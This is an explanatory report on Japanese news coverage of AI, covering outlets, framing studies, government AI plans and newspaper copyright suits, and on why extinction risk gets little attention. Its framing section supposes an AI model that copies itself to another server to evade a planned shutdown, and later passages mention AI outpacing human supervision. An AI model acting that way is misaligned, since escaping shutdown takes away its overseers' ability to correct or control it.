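# Japanese news coverage of AI and why it says little about existential risk

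## Which news outlets are meant, and what counts as existential-risk framing?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Researchers and heads of AI companies have warned of it publicly for several years, and their warnings are now a familiar subject in the British and American press. Japanese news organisations have a reputation for treating AI instead as a source of economic growth, a remedy for the shortage of workers, a help to an ageing population, and a branch of robotics. Testing that reputation requires deciding which news organisations to examine and which stories would count as evidence against it.

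### Newspapers, agencies and broadcasters

Japan has five national daily newspapers, the Yomiuri, Asahi, Mainichi, Nikkei and Sankei, and a large regional press. Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026), the country page of a yearly international survey of news use, puts total daily circulation at 24 million copies in October 2025, down 6.57% in a year. Nihon Shinbun Kyokai's *Circulation and Households*, the newspaper publishers' association's statistical series, shows that circulation fell from 53.7 million in 2000 to 28.6 million in 2023, or from more than one copy per household to about one for every two households.

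| Daily | Copies | Broad leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yomiuri | 5.3 million (late 2025) | Centre-right, conservative |
| Asahi | 3.3 million (morning edition, early 2025) | Centre-left, liberal |
| Mainichi | About 1.5 million (older count) | Centre-left, liberal |
| Nikkei | 1.25 million in print, 1.21 million digital | Business paper, centre-right, pro-market |
| Sankei | 0.84 million (morning edition, 2024) | Right-wing, nationalist |

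The figures come from different dates, so only the ranking by size is reliable (the Reuters Institute puts the Yomiuri at "nearly 6m", well above the late-2025 figure). The political labels come largely from disputes over the constitution, defence and wartime history, and may not carry over to AI.

The five national dailies account for roughly half of all copies sold. Regional papers make up much of the rest, and the Chunichi Shimbun of Nagoya and its sister paper in Tokyo together outsell the Mainichi. Regional papers get much of their national and foreign news from Kyodo News, a non-profit cooperative of newspapers and broadcasters, so a single Kyodo story about AI can run in dozens of papers that a study of the national dailies would not cover. Jiji Press, the other general news agency, is smaller and strongest in financial and government news.

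Television reaches more people than print. NHK, the public broadcaster, gets most of its funding from licence fees. The five commercial networks each have ties to a national daily: Nippon TV to the Yomiuri, TV Asahi to the Asahi, TBS (more loosely) to the Mainichi, TV Tokyo to the Nikkei and Fuji TV to the Sankei. The networks also run a joint streaming service, TVer, whose 44 million monthly users watch drama and entertainment as well as news.

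The best recent figures on daily news habits come from a door-to-door survey that the Japan Press Research Institute ran in July and August 2025, with 2,665 replies from a random sample of 5,000 adults. Nippon.com's *Internet Top Source for News in Japan, But Not Most Trusted* reports that 46.5% of respondents checked news online every day, 46.1% got it from commercial television, 35.8% from NHK and 33.4% from newspapers. Respondents rated their trust in NHK at 66.8 out of 100, newspapers at 66.2 and online news at 47.4. The survey found that 50.1% of households subscribed to a newspaper, down from 88.6% in fiscal 2008. The 50.1% figure may be slightly too high, since 24 million copies across some 58 million households is about 0.41 per household, and people who answer the door to a surveyor may be more likely to subscribe.

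The online figure overlaps with the audience for traditional outlets. Yahoo! and LINE, the country's dominant messaging app, both offer aggregated news alongside their own, so someone who has never bought a copy of the Asahi newspaper may see its articles on a phone every morning. The Reuters Institute uses "reach" to mean the share of people in an online poll who recall using a brand for news in the past week. That is a looser test than daily use, and it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading or watching.

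### Why The Japan Times is a poor stand-in

Many foreign readers follow Japanese news through The Japan Times and Japan Today because both are in English, and a fair number of foreign studies draw on them for the same reason. The Japan Times is the country's largest English-language daily, with a circulation of about 44,000, roughly one copy for every 120 of the Yomiuri. Japan Today is published only online. Much of the audience for both consists of foreign residents and readers abroad, and both run many stories from international news agencies.

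The wire copy is the bigger problem, and it can mislead in either direction. If the head of a London laboratory warns that AI could end humanity and The Japan Times prints a French agency's report of the warning, a search of that paper finds "Japanese coverage" of extinction risk, although no Japanese reporter worked on the story and few Japanese people read it. The same search would miss a ten-part series in the Mainichi. The English editions of the big dailies better reflect what Japanese people read, but editors select their stories for foreigners. English-language pages can therefore show that a Japanese outlet ran a particular story, but not how common such stories are in Japanese.

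### Frames, and how researchers count them

A frame is the angle a journalist chooses for a story, which determines what the problem is, who is responsible and what somebody should do about it. Suppose an AI company publishes a report that its newest model copied itself to another server during a test, after reading that engineers planned to switch it off. One newspaper's headline is "AI evades shutdown in test; scientists fear humans could lose control for good". Another's is "New AI model fails safety test; Japanese firms may delay office rollout". Both are accurate. In the first story, the problem is a threat to humanity's future, the AI industry is responsible for building something it may not be able to control, and the obvious remedy is to slow the industry down or regulate it. In the second, the problem is a late product, the supplier is responsible, and the remedy is a patch.

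Existential-risk framing means news text that presents AI mainly as a possible cause of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss. Only the shutdown story is an example. The rollout story might well quote a scientist on human extinction in its ninth paragraph, but that would be a passing mention, though a search engine would treat the two articles the same.

An opinion column devoted to dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction is harder to classify. It falls outside the frame because it doesn't present AI as a threat to the species, but it does show that the newspaper thought the idea worth discussing. Such a column is evidence against the claim that Japanese newspapers *ignore* existential risk, but not against the claim that they seldom present AI as an existential threat.

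Content analysis is the systematic coding or counting of what a defined sample of news texts contains. In a full analysis, researchers choose the outlets and dates, draw a sample, write rules for classifying each article, have at least two people apply the rules, and check how often those people agree. A keyword count takes the least work. *Japanese Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (Aoyagi and Hayakawa, 2026) tracks coverage in the Asahi, Yomiuri and Mainichi. A series like that is good evidence of how much attention a subject gets, but it doesn't show how the articles frame the subject.

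Kawashima's book chapter *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, on how Japanese society's view of AI, robots and cyborgs has changed, is a useful model of the method for AI. Kawashima searched the databases of three newspapers for articles up to the end of June 2020, choosing the Yomiuri and Asahi because they have the most readers and write for a general public, and the Nikkei because much discussion of AI was expected to come from an economic or management angle. The only search term for AI was 人工知能 ("artificial intelligence"). Kawashima left out the regional pages because the databases begin to include them at different dates, and doubled the count for the first six months of 2020 to estimate the full year.

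Each of these choices affects what a study can find. A sample that is one-third Nikkei will lean towards business stories, unlike the climate series, which has the Mainichi in the Nikkei's place. Japanese papers used to spell out 人工知能 and put "AI" in brackets after it, but now they often use "AI" alone, especially in 生成AI ("generative AI"). Anyone who repeated Kawashima's search for the long form today would miss those articles. Newspapers are also only part of the subject, and Kawashima grants that a study confined to the years since 1995 would have to include what people write on the internet.

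### Four kinds of danger

"AI risk" in a headline can refer to at least four things.

A risk from AI is existential if AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take the important decisions away from humans. Loss of control is included because a humanity that survives with no say over its own future has also lost its prospects. The loss must be permanent and affect humanity as a whole, so a factory robot that keeps running after someone presses its stop button doesn't qualify.

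Large-scale catastrophes short of extinction include an epidemic that terrorists engineer with an AI system's help, or an attack that takes down a national power grid. Such events might kill millions of people, but the survivors would rebuild.

Present social harms are those that have already led to court cases and complaints: fraud with cloned voices, fake videos at election time, discrimination, leaks of personal data, and use of artists' work without permission.

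Economic risk includes lost jobs and a crash in AI shares. In Japan it also includes the fear of falling behind the United States and China, which is a fear of having too little AI. A researcher who recorded only whether articles mention risk would group stories about that fear with stories about human extinction.

Writers on Japanese policy often use fewer categories. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper from a Washington think tank's programme on Japan, has two. The first, "real social risks", accompanies any new technology and arises when people use it in ways that conflict with shared norms such as safety and human rights. The second is the fear that today's AI will develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) and threaten humanity's survival. The distinction is useful, but the AI-assisted epidemic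 doesn't clearly fit either category. The paper also describes existential risk as an anxiety that typically appears at the "hype" stage, just before a technology spreads, which already implies a judgement about how serious the danger is. It is better to leave likelihood out when counting news stories. An article belongs in the existential category if it presents existential catastrophe as a real possibility, regardless of how likely the coder thinks it is.

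### The Japanese words

No single Japanese phrase does the work of "existential risk", and most of the candidates have busy lives elsewhere in the paper.

| Word | Reading | Meaning | Where else it turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人類滅亡 | *jinrui metsubō* | Downfall of humankind | Nuclear war, asteroids, prophecies, film reviews |
| 絶滅 | *zetsumetsu* | Extinction | Endangered species |
| 存亡リスク, 実存的リスク | *sonbō risuku*, *jitsuzonteki risuku* | Existential risk | Mostly specialist writing |
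| 破局的リスク | *hakyokuteki risuku* | Catastrophic risk | Disasters, finance; 破局 alone is also the word for a celebrity break-up |
| 超知能 | *chōchinō* | Superintelligence | Company strategy, investment |
| 制御不能 | *seigyo funō* | Impossible to control | Aircraft, forest fires |
| 暴走 | *bōsō* | Running out of control | Cars, motorcycle gangs, politics |
| シンギュラリティ | *shingyurariti* | Singularity | Business seminars, forecasts about jobs |

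暴走 is the most misleading of these terms. Reporters use it for a car that shoots across a pavement because the driver has hit the wrong pedal. 暴走族 (*bōsōzoku*) are motorcycle gangs, and opposition politicians accuse governments of 暴走 when a bill goes through too fast. Adding "AI" to the search removes only some of the irrelevant stories. For example, the invented headline AI搭載の配送ロボットが暴走、3人けが ("AI delivery robot runs out of control, three hurt") contains both terms but concerns product safety. Reporters may also use 暴走 for a chatbot that starts insulting its users or a trading program that sells everything in a minute. A searcher can't drop the term, because it also appears in stories about AI permanently escaping human control.

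An article that discusses シンギュラリティ (the singularity) doesn't necessarily frame AI as an existential risk, because the term often sounds hopeful. It refers to the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict, which popular accounts often date to 2045. Some writers treat that as a threat to humanity, but many others use the term to discuss which jobs will remain or what to study at university. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank, has for years cited the singularity as a reason to invest in AI.

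Kawashima's results for サイボーグ ("cyborg"), a much rarer word, show how badly such a search can go wrong. Most of the articles were about comics, animation and films. Others were about cars, teams and racehorses with "Cyborg" in their names, or athletes whose performances seemed superhuman. Adding the English spelling brought in more articles, most of which printed a web address containing "cyborg". The search for "robot" returned two articles from before 1920, when the word did not yet exist, because archivists had labeled them with it decades later. These results don't measure the false hits for 暴走, but they give little reason to trust a raw count of that word.

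Searches also miss relevant articles. A sentence saying that AI could destroy humanity may well use the verb 滅ぼす (*horobosu*), which shares only its first character with the noun 滅亡. A writer may also discuss AI ruling over people (支配, *shihai*) or whether humankind will continue (存続, *sonzoku*) without using any of the words in the table. The workable procedure is to search for "AI" and 人工知能, each paired with a long list of such terms, then read every article returned and decide which of the four dangers it is mainly about. The number that remains also has to be compared with the total number of AI stories. Fifty stories in a year is about one a week, but that is a small share if the same papers ran several thousand on AI.

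## What do Japanese newspapers and broadcasters say AI is for?

Japanese newspapers began writing about AI in quantity when it looked like a promising business technology, and most of the evidence suggests they have continued to treat it that way. Their stories present AI as a way to raise productivity and national competitiveness and, more recently, to do work that a shrinking population leaves undone. The evidence is patchy, though. Two researchers have counted words in Japanese-language newspapers, one up to 2018 and the other up to 2020. Another team coded English-language articles about robots, and a fourth study covers editorials on the government's AI plan. Only those editorials date from after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and none of the four studies includes television.

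### A business story from the start

The longest series is in Kawashima's chapter, *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, whose counts for the Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei begin in 1956, the year in which the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared. Accounts of the field usually describe three AI booms: one in the late 1950s and 1960s, one in the 1980s and one from 2014. The earliest left almost no trace in Japanese newsprint. Researchers were writing programs that searched mazes and played games, and the American Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, but Japanese households were still buying their first washing machines. Industrial robots spread through the country's factories in the 1970s without changing this, because reporters rarely connected them with AI. (They covered the television robot Astro Boy mainly as part of the rise of animation.)

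The counts rose in the mid-1980s in all three papers, most steeply in Nikkei. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that answer questions by applying logical rules to a database of specialists' knowledge. People hoped to use them for pension and inheritance advice, medical diagnosis, finding faults in machinery, serving customers at a counter and legal work. Japanese companies dominated the world market in memory chips, the trade ministry was backing a "Fifth Generation" computer, and the Nikkei share average climbed from 10,000 in 1984 to 38,915 in 1989. Kawashima thinks the confidence of this period made the public receptive to AI. A Nikkei headline of 29 December 1984 read 人工知能、実用化へ急ピッチ ("Artificial intelligence moves rapidly towards practical use"). The article was about putting AI to work, but it also discussed the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which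 kills most of its crew.

The number of articles fell from about 1989 and stayed low until 2012. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and Sony began selling its robot dog AIBO in 1999, but these events and the films *A.I.* and *I, Robot* increased coverage only slightly. Coverage rose sharply in 2014, to far above its 1980s level, and peaked in 2018.

The decline after 2018 is harder to interpret. Kawashima wonders whether the press had given its readers too much coverage of the subject. The search also missed articles that use only the short form "AI", which could explain part of the decline. But articles containing ロボット ("robot") also declined from 2019, and nobody abbreviates that word, so at least some of the drop was probably real.

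Robots entered the papers in a similar way. Nikkei's count of robot articles jumped in 1982, when industrial robots were in the news, and then stayed at around 300 a year for three decades. The Yomiuri and Asahi counts grew more slowly, first peaked in 2005 and rose again with the AI boom. Nikkei published more articles than the other two papers on both AI and robots, but the fewest articles about cyborgs. Kawashima attributes this to cyborgs having no obvious effect on business and being far from a usable product. By the same standard, Nikkei would publish little about human extinction. But no paper ran more than 22 cyborg articles in any year, so these counts are weak evidence of how Nikkei chooses its stories.

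Nikkei's lead in the keyword count is good evidence that Japanese readers were most likely to come across AI in its pages. The count is weaker evidence of what they read about AI, because it doesn't show how articles framed the subject, and a business newspaper is bound to cover AI as a business story. The Yomiuri and Asahi, which had far more readers, gave AI less space during the 1980s boom.

### AI as a new kind of worker

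Prosperity supported the boom of the 1980s, but the one that began in 2014 came during a long period of economic trouble. Kawashima attributes the later boom mostly to AI having become easy to imagine, now that people carried smartphones and used search engines, speech recognition and machine translation every day. In *AI Boom Analysis Using Time Series Data in Word Embeddings*, Tanioka of Tokushima University argues instead that it happened because Japanese businesses had started to see AI as a source of labour.

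Tanioka studied about 45,000 articles from the front page of Nikkei's morning edition between 2000 and 2018. To decide which words belonged to the topic of AI, Tanioka used word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (300 of them here), which a program learns from a large body of text in such a way that words used in similar contexts end up with similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two words, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

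cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the words have little to do with each other. The embeddings had already been trained on a collection of Japanese web pages. In that collection the nearest neighbour of 人工知能 was a common typing error, 人口知能, which means "population intelligence". "Robot" scored 0.63, "computer" 0.61 and "care robot" (介護ロボット) 0.57. "Care robot" ranked 18th and "human" 67th. These rankings reflect how people wrote on the web and include nothing from Nikkei, so the result for "care robot" doesn't show that Japanese newspapers link AI with old age.

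Tanioka then counted how often words with a score above 0.55 appeared on Nikkei's front page, and found ten that did. "Computer" made up 72% of these mentions in 2000 and 42% by 2004. The total barely changed in 2012 and 2013, even though a neural network's win in a major image-recognition contest in 2012 set off the current era of AI research. Mentions of "robot" began to rise in about 2014, followed by "AI" and 人工知能. "Machine learning" first appeared in 2015. Mentions of the two terms for AI surged between 2016 and 2018, and by 2018 they and "robot" made up 94% of the total. Google searches for AI rose over the same period, but much less abruptly.

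The order of events supports part of the Japanese reputation, since robots returned to the front page of the country's main business newspaper before AI arrived there. The evidence for the claim about labour is weaker. Tanioka notes that the steepest growth began about when a 2016 government projection set out which jobs AI would create, change or replace, with supermarket cashiers, call-centre staff and payroll clerks among those at risk. But Google DeepMind's AlphaGo also beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and finding out which event contributed more to the surge would require reading the articles as well as counting words.

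Another problem is that the cut-off excluded "robot weapon", which scored 0.53, and "military robot" and "technological singularity", which both scored 0.51. If Nikkei had started to run alarming front-page stories about any of them, Tanioka's graph would not have shown it. The study therefore shows that attention to AI and robots rose, but not how much of that attention was anxious. Tanioka did encounter some anxiety in person, when pupils at high schools in Tokushima kept asking whether AI would take people's jobs. They were told that today's AI replaces only part of human intelligence, that they needn't worry for now, and that they should learn to build it or use it well.

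The boom in AI coverage extended to television. NHK's documentary series on AI, which began in 2016 with the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu as its guide, had the question 天使か悪魔か ("angel or devil?") in its title. The title gives danger equal weight, which is surprising given the newspaper figures, but it doesn't show how the programmes divided their time. Because television has a larger audience, the lack of any count of broadcasts is a bigger gap in the evidence than the lack of newspaper figures after 2020.

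### Fewer harms, in English at least

*Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (De Boer, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether newspapers cover social robots favourably, comparing The Japan Times and China Daily with The Guardian and The New York Times. Social robots are machines that interact with people, such as a companion for a nursing-home resident, but not industrial machines such as a welding arm in a car plant. The study drew 30 articles at random from each newspaper's coverage between 2009 and 2018. Five coders recorded each article's tone towards the robots and whether it described good or bad consequences for society, the economy, morality, fairness, and health and safety.

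| What the coders recorded | Eastern papers (60 items) | Western papers (58 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 47 (78%) | 23 (40%) |
| Neutral tone | 9 (15%) | 17 (29%) |
| Negative tone | 4 (7%) | 18 (31%) |
| Economic benefits | 28 (47%) | 12 (21%) |
| Economic harms | 10 (17%) | 9 (16%) |
| Social benefits | 39 (65%) | 40 (69%) |
| Social harms | 10 (17%) | 22 (38%) |
| Health and safety benefits | 28 (47%) | 30 (52%) |
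| Health and safety harms | 5 (8%) | 20 (34%) |
| Harm to fairness or equality | 2 (3%) | 11 (19%) |

This table gives 18 negative items for the Western papers, where De Boer and colleagues print 40. They appear to have swapped two cells. Elsewhere they report 22 negative items across all four papers, 4 of them Eastern, which leaves 18 for the Western papers. With 18, the three tones also add up to 58.

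Both groups of papers were about equally likely to describe robots as good for society or for people's health. The Eastern papers mentioned economic benefits more than twice as often, and they were much less likely to mention harm to society, safety or equality. These four differences are too large to put down to chance, even allowing for the study's dozen or so comparisons. Much of the more positive tone in the East therefore came from journalists leaving out harms. The study also tested the hypothesis that enthusiasm would fade as people got used to robots. It found no change between 2009–2013 and 2014–2018, but only 26 of the 118 items came from the earlier years.

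The paper has no separate figures for The Japan Times, but the totals set some limits if each newspaper contributed 30 items. Even if every China Daily article was positive, at least 17 of the 30 from The Japan Times (57%) must have been positive, compared with 40% for the Western papers. In a sample of 30, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. At most 4 of the 30 were negative. Economic benefits appeared in 28 Eastern articles, but in principle all 28 could have come from China Daily, a state-owned paper in a country whose government was promoting robotics. The Japanese share is therefore least certain for the finding that best fits Japan's reputation. De Boer and colleagues reproduce one Japan Times story as an illustration, a July 2014 report in which SoftBank's Masayoshi Son argued that robots could solve Japan's labour problems.

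The coders also disagreed often at first. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In a trial on 24 articles, alpha was 0.60 for economic benefits, 0.47 for economic harms, 0.35 for health and safety harms and 0.10 for moral benefits. Some coders had included articles on robotics or AI in general, and others had judged the tone of the whole article instead of its tone towards robots. After the team discussed the disagreements, rewrote the instructions and coded again, every figure was 0.70 or higher. Revising a codebook is normal, but agreement reached after discussion is weaker evidence of how well new coders would agree.

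The study offers only indirect evidence about coverage of existential risk, because it concerns companion robots and its codebook had no category for catastrophe. An article about machines wiping out humanity would presumably have been coded under health and safety, along with articles about individual accidents. The study also cautions that Asian newspapers in Asian languages may frame robots differently. Its result at most suggests that The Japan Times was more positive about companion robots than its British and American counterparts were.

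### Editorials on the national plan

The Japanese government already had an official account of what AI was for when generative AI became news. A law passed in 2025 provides for a national AI plan. The cabinet approved the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025 under the slogan "Japan Rebooted". It adopted *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026.

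Maruyama's 2026 conference study, *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, analysed the vocabulary of editorials responding to the December plan. The editorials focused on national strategy, economic growth and competition between countries, and also repeatedly discussed the risks of AI and people who might misuse it. This is the best recent evidence on Japanese-language coverage, because editorials state a newspaper's own opinion and these are from the relevant period.

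Maruyama also used correspondence analysis to see how the editorials differed. The method counts how often each text uses each word and compares those counts with what they would be if every text used words in the same proportions. If "regulation" makes up one word in 200 across all the editorials but one in 50 in a particular newspaper's, the method places that newspaper and that word on the same side of a map. The map's main axis shows the largest difference among the texts, and the next axis shows the largest difference that remains.

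Maruyama's main axis runs from promoting the economy and using AI services to strict risk management and regulation. The next runs from the concerns of industry, such as skilled staff and corporate infrastructure, to those of individuals, such as their rights, safety and security. The editorials were therefore divided in large part over danger, which is evidence that Japanese newspapers did not merely cheer the plan on. But the dangers Maruyama describes are ones that a government manages while it promotes AI. Neither axis runs from wanting to build more capable systems to thinking that doing so could end in extinction.

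A map of this kind shows only where the editorials differ. A theme they all shared, such as regret that Japan had fallen behind, would sit near the centre and not shape the axes, however often the writers mentioned it. The subject also skews the results, since a journalist responding to an industrial strategy will naturally write about industry. The conference summary gives neither the number of editorials nor the names of the newspapers, which is a serious omission because even a handful of texts can produce a tidy map.

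### Too few people to do the work

The government's argument for AI starts from a shortage of people. In the Japanese text of the December plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the Cabinet Office presented AI as a possible answer to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It added that Japan should adopt AI ahead of the rest of the world because it has so many social problems, beginning with the lack of workers in the regions.

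The ruling Liberal Democratic Party went further in April 2026. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called Japan a 課題先進国 (*kadai senshinkoku*), roughly "a country that is ahead of others in having problems", and described this as the greatest possible opportunity for introducing AI. The reasoning is that the worse a country's labour shortage, the more it gains from automation, and few countries have a worse shortage than Japan. When a haulage company can't find drivers, for example, a self-driving lorry fills a vacancy instead of taking somebody's job.

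The party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the English edition, also warns of unemployment, unstable wages and widening gaps between regions, and calls for retraining and stronger safety nets. The cabinet's July plan likewise lists effects on employment among the risks of AI. Even so, the reason for acting is the labour shortage, with job loss treated as a problem to manage along the way.

News agencies reported the government's reasoning largely unchanged. On 7 July 2026, Jiji Press's *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* reported the government's view that "AI transformation", a fundamental review of how people work with AI, was urgent because of population decline. It named medical and elderly care among the fields concerned. Three days later, the agency's *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* described a draft strategy for AI systems tailored to particular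 industries and tasks, from drug development to police work. The strategy's stated aims were to address labour shortages and strengthen national power.

Elder care is less prominent than Japan's image abroad would suggest. It appears in both plans and in the white paper, but as one item in long lists of fields that also include finance, farming, shipbuilding and disaster response. In these documents, ageing matters chiefly because it reduces the number of people at work. None of the studies counts stories about care, so the popular idea that Japanese coverage of AI is full of robots looking after the old is untested.

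### Robots under a new name

Robots have a large place in the plans under the term フィジカルAI ("physical AI"), which means AI that acts in the physical world through machines, including self-driving vehicles, systems that run factories, and robots that work alongside people. Physical AI appeals to Japan because, although American companies lead in chatbots, Japan has strong makers of industrial robots and precision parts, and skilled workers whose know-how could become training data. In the white paper, the party proposed using physical AI in manufacturing, logistics, long-term care, infrastructure and disaster response to make up for staff shortages and take over dangerous jobs. The party also worried that China was already mass-producing humanoid robots at falling prices.

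The July plan pairs physical AI (robots above all) with "vertical AI", the tailored systems in Jiji's story. Vertical AI is supposed to come first. A shipyard, for example, would use it to record what its experienced workers know, and robots could later act on that record. The rhetoric emphasizes robots, which also make better pictures for newspapers and television, but the government expects more than twice as much investment in vertical AI. A footnote in the Japanese text, again titled *人工知能基本計画（案）*, puts the expected public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 at 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for semiconductors.

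This emphasis fits the older newspaper counts, in which articles about robots and articles about AI rose together after 2014. It also affects how readers are likely to picture the dangers. A warehouse robot can injure someone, and the usual remedies are safety standards, insurance and liability rules, all of which the party asked for in its white paper. Those remedies offer little protection against a system that copies itself to servers around the world.

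### The fear of being left behind

The strongest language in the plans concerns Japan's position among other countries. In December the Cabinet Office wrote that public and private efforts around the world had come to resemble 総力戦 (*sōryokusen*, "total war"), and that Japan was trailing even countries with smaller economies. It said it was time for a 反転攻勢 (*hanten kōsei*), a military term for a counter-offensive. The official English translation of the July plan uses the milder "recovery push".

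Trade is part of the same worry. Japan pays foreign companies more for cloud computing, software, online advertising and similar services than it earns from selling them abroad, a difference known in Japan as the "digital deficit" (デジタル赤字). The December plan lists closing this deficit among the reasons for building AI at home and selling it overseas. By July the government was also speaking of "AI sovereignty", by which it meant avoiding heavy dependence on any one country or company while continuing to work with allies. It conceded that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment up to 2025. In its white paper, the party made the same complaint and described the United States, China and Europe as all moving fast.

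News reports can follow the official text closely. In *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), Jiji reported that Japan lagged behind both advanced nations and smaller economies and that the gap was growing every year. Apart from the phrase "it warns", which marks the source, this is nearly a translation of the sentence in the plan. Jiji then reported the government's remedy, which was to use the country's high-quality data and communications networks.

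Jiji's stories are limited evidence because they are short English-language items about government announcements, so they naturally repeat what the government announced. They show that the official themes reached the news in recognisable form, but not what share of all Japanese AI coverage those themes make up, or how an Asahi feature writer or an NHK producer covers AI when there is no announcement to report. Maruyama's editorials are better evidence on that last point, and they expressed a good deal of worry about risk alongside the worry about competition.

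### Risk as an obstacle to use

The plans also discuss risk at length. The December list includes wrong answers, discrimination, crime, excessive dependence on AI, violations of privacy and copyright, environmental damage, false information, job insecurity and cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office wants to deal with these partly because they make the public uneasy. It said Japan must dispel this unease if people are to try AI and the country is to benefit.

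The July plan is more serious in tone. The government was now concerned about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and about cyberattacks that such agents could design and run without human help. When a draft came out in June, Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) led with the misuse of AI and connected the change to powerful new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The July text also mentions large-scale breakdowns caused by chains of malfunctions, and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Some of these could kill a great many people, but the plan does not describe extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

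The omission is striking because the government's July plan notes that "AI creating AI" has become possible now that AI can write software. People who fear losing control of AI often start from this development, since systems that improve their successors might soon advance faster than humans can supervise them. The plan lists it as one of several advances that make AI agents more useful, and concludes that a country's economic and military strength will depend on how well it adopts them.

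The subcommittee behind the party's white paper listed 26 meetings between October 2025 and April 2026. Its guests included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had both signed a 2023 public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The agenda for Amodei covered his company's history, its vision of responsible AI and its plans for the Japanese market. Legg's session was about the arrival of artificial general intelligence and Japan's potential. The white paper began by quoting Legg on the "enormous transformation" that was only beginning, and went on to compare AI with steam, electricity and the internet.

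## Which dangers do they report, and how rare is talk of extinction?

Japanese news organisations report AI causing harm, and in their copyright coverage the biggest newspapers are reporting harm to themselves. The Yomiuri has also endorsed a warning that unchecked AI could bring down democracy. The claim that Japanese coverage neglects existential risk is therefore about one kind of danger rather than risk in general, and none of the studies described so far measured how often that kind appears.

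### Copyright, with the newspapers as plaintiffs

On 7 August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American company, in the Tokyo District Court. Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which searches the web for a user's question and uses a language model to summarise what it finds. A conventional search engine returns a list of links, which may bring readers to a newspaper's site. Arab News' *Major Japan newspaper sues 'free-riding' AI firm Perplexity* (2025) reports that the Yomiuri is claiming 2.2 billion yen ($14.7 million) for 120,000 articles that it says Perplexity used without permission between February and June. That is about 18,000 yen an article.

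Nikkei and the Asahi followed with lawsuits against Perplexity on 26 August, each seeking an injunction and another 2.2 billion yen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three allegations: that Perplexity copied and stored articles, ignored robots.txt (a file listing the pages a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone), and showed users inaccurate summaries under the newspapers' names. The third allegation concerns false information, which readers will blame on the newspaper credited with it.

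Japanese law complicates the dispute. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone copy a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the rights holder. Data analysis is one such purpose. Training a language model normally qualifies too, since the developer wants statistical patterns rather than to enjoy the work. This is why Japan is described as a "machine-learning paradise", a phrase the lawyers Ota and Sasaki repeat in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (2025), a newsletter that the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (unrelated to the newspaper) published on the two lawsuits.

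An answer engine fits the exception less well, because someone who asks about yesterday's cabinet meeting and reads a summary of an Asahi report is using the summary for the same purpose as the article. OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026), an entry in an incident database with AI-generated summaries, instead describes the harm as training on paid content without consent, which would probably be the weaker complaint under Article 30-4. Perplexity disputes the claims in both suits, as a second entry, *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026), also records.

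The three plaintiffs sell roughly four-fifths of the print copies of the five national dailies. Being plaintiffs doesn't make their reporting on copyright wrong, but it gives their editors a reason to treat copyright as one of the main dangers of AI. Unlike the risk of human extinction, copyright is a dispute in which the injury is to their own business, their lawyers already have the facts, and each step in court gives them something new to report.

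Nobody has shown how far this interest biases the coverage. One could test this by comparing the plaintiffs' copyright stories before and after August 2025 with those in the Mainichi and Sankei, which did not join that month's suits. The comparison would be imperfect because those two papers also depend on copyright.

### The Yomiuri warns of social collapse

The most alarming statement about AI from a Japanese newspaper company is a joint proposal on generative AI by the Yomiuri's holding company and NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications company. The two companies had been studying the subject together since autumn 2023 and published the proposal on 8 April 2024, well before the warnings of 2026. NTT (2024) announced it in English the same day.

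Pipeline's *NTT Announces Joint Proposal on Generative AI* reproduces the proposal's mild opening. The companies expect generative AI to raise labour productivity, but they note that nobody can fully guarantee its accuracy and warn that unlimited use could cause problems "for humanity and society". They conclude that people must balance controlling AI with using it.

According to Asiae's *Japan NTT and Yomiuri*, a Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, the companies argued that designers build AI to hold users' attention without any foundation in morality or accuracy, and that this undermines human dignity. They warned that, in the worst case, unrestrained AI could cause democracy and social order to collapse, leading to war. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that the companies wanted officials to revise the laws on AI, and that they expected it to improve productivity "to a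 certain degree".

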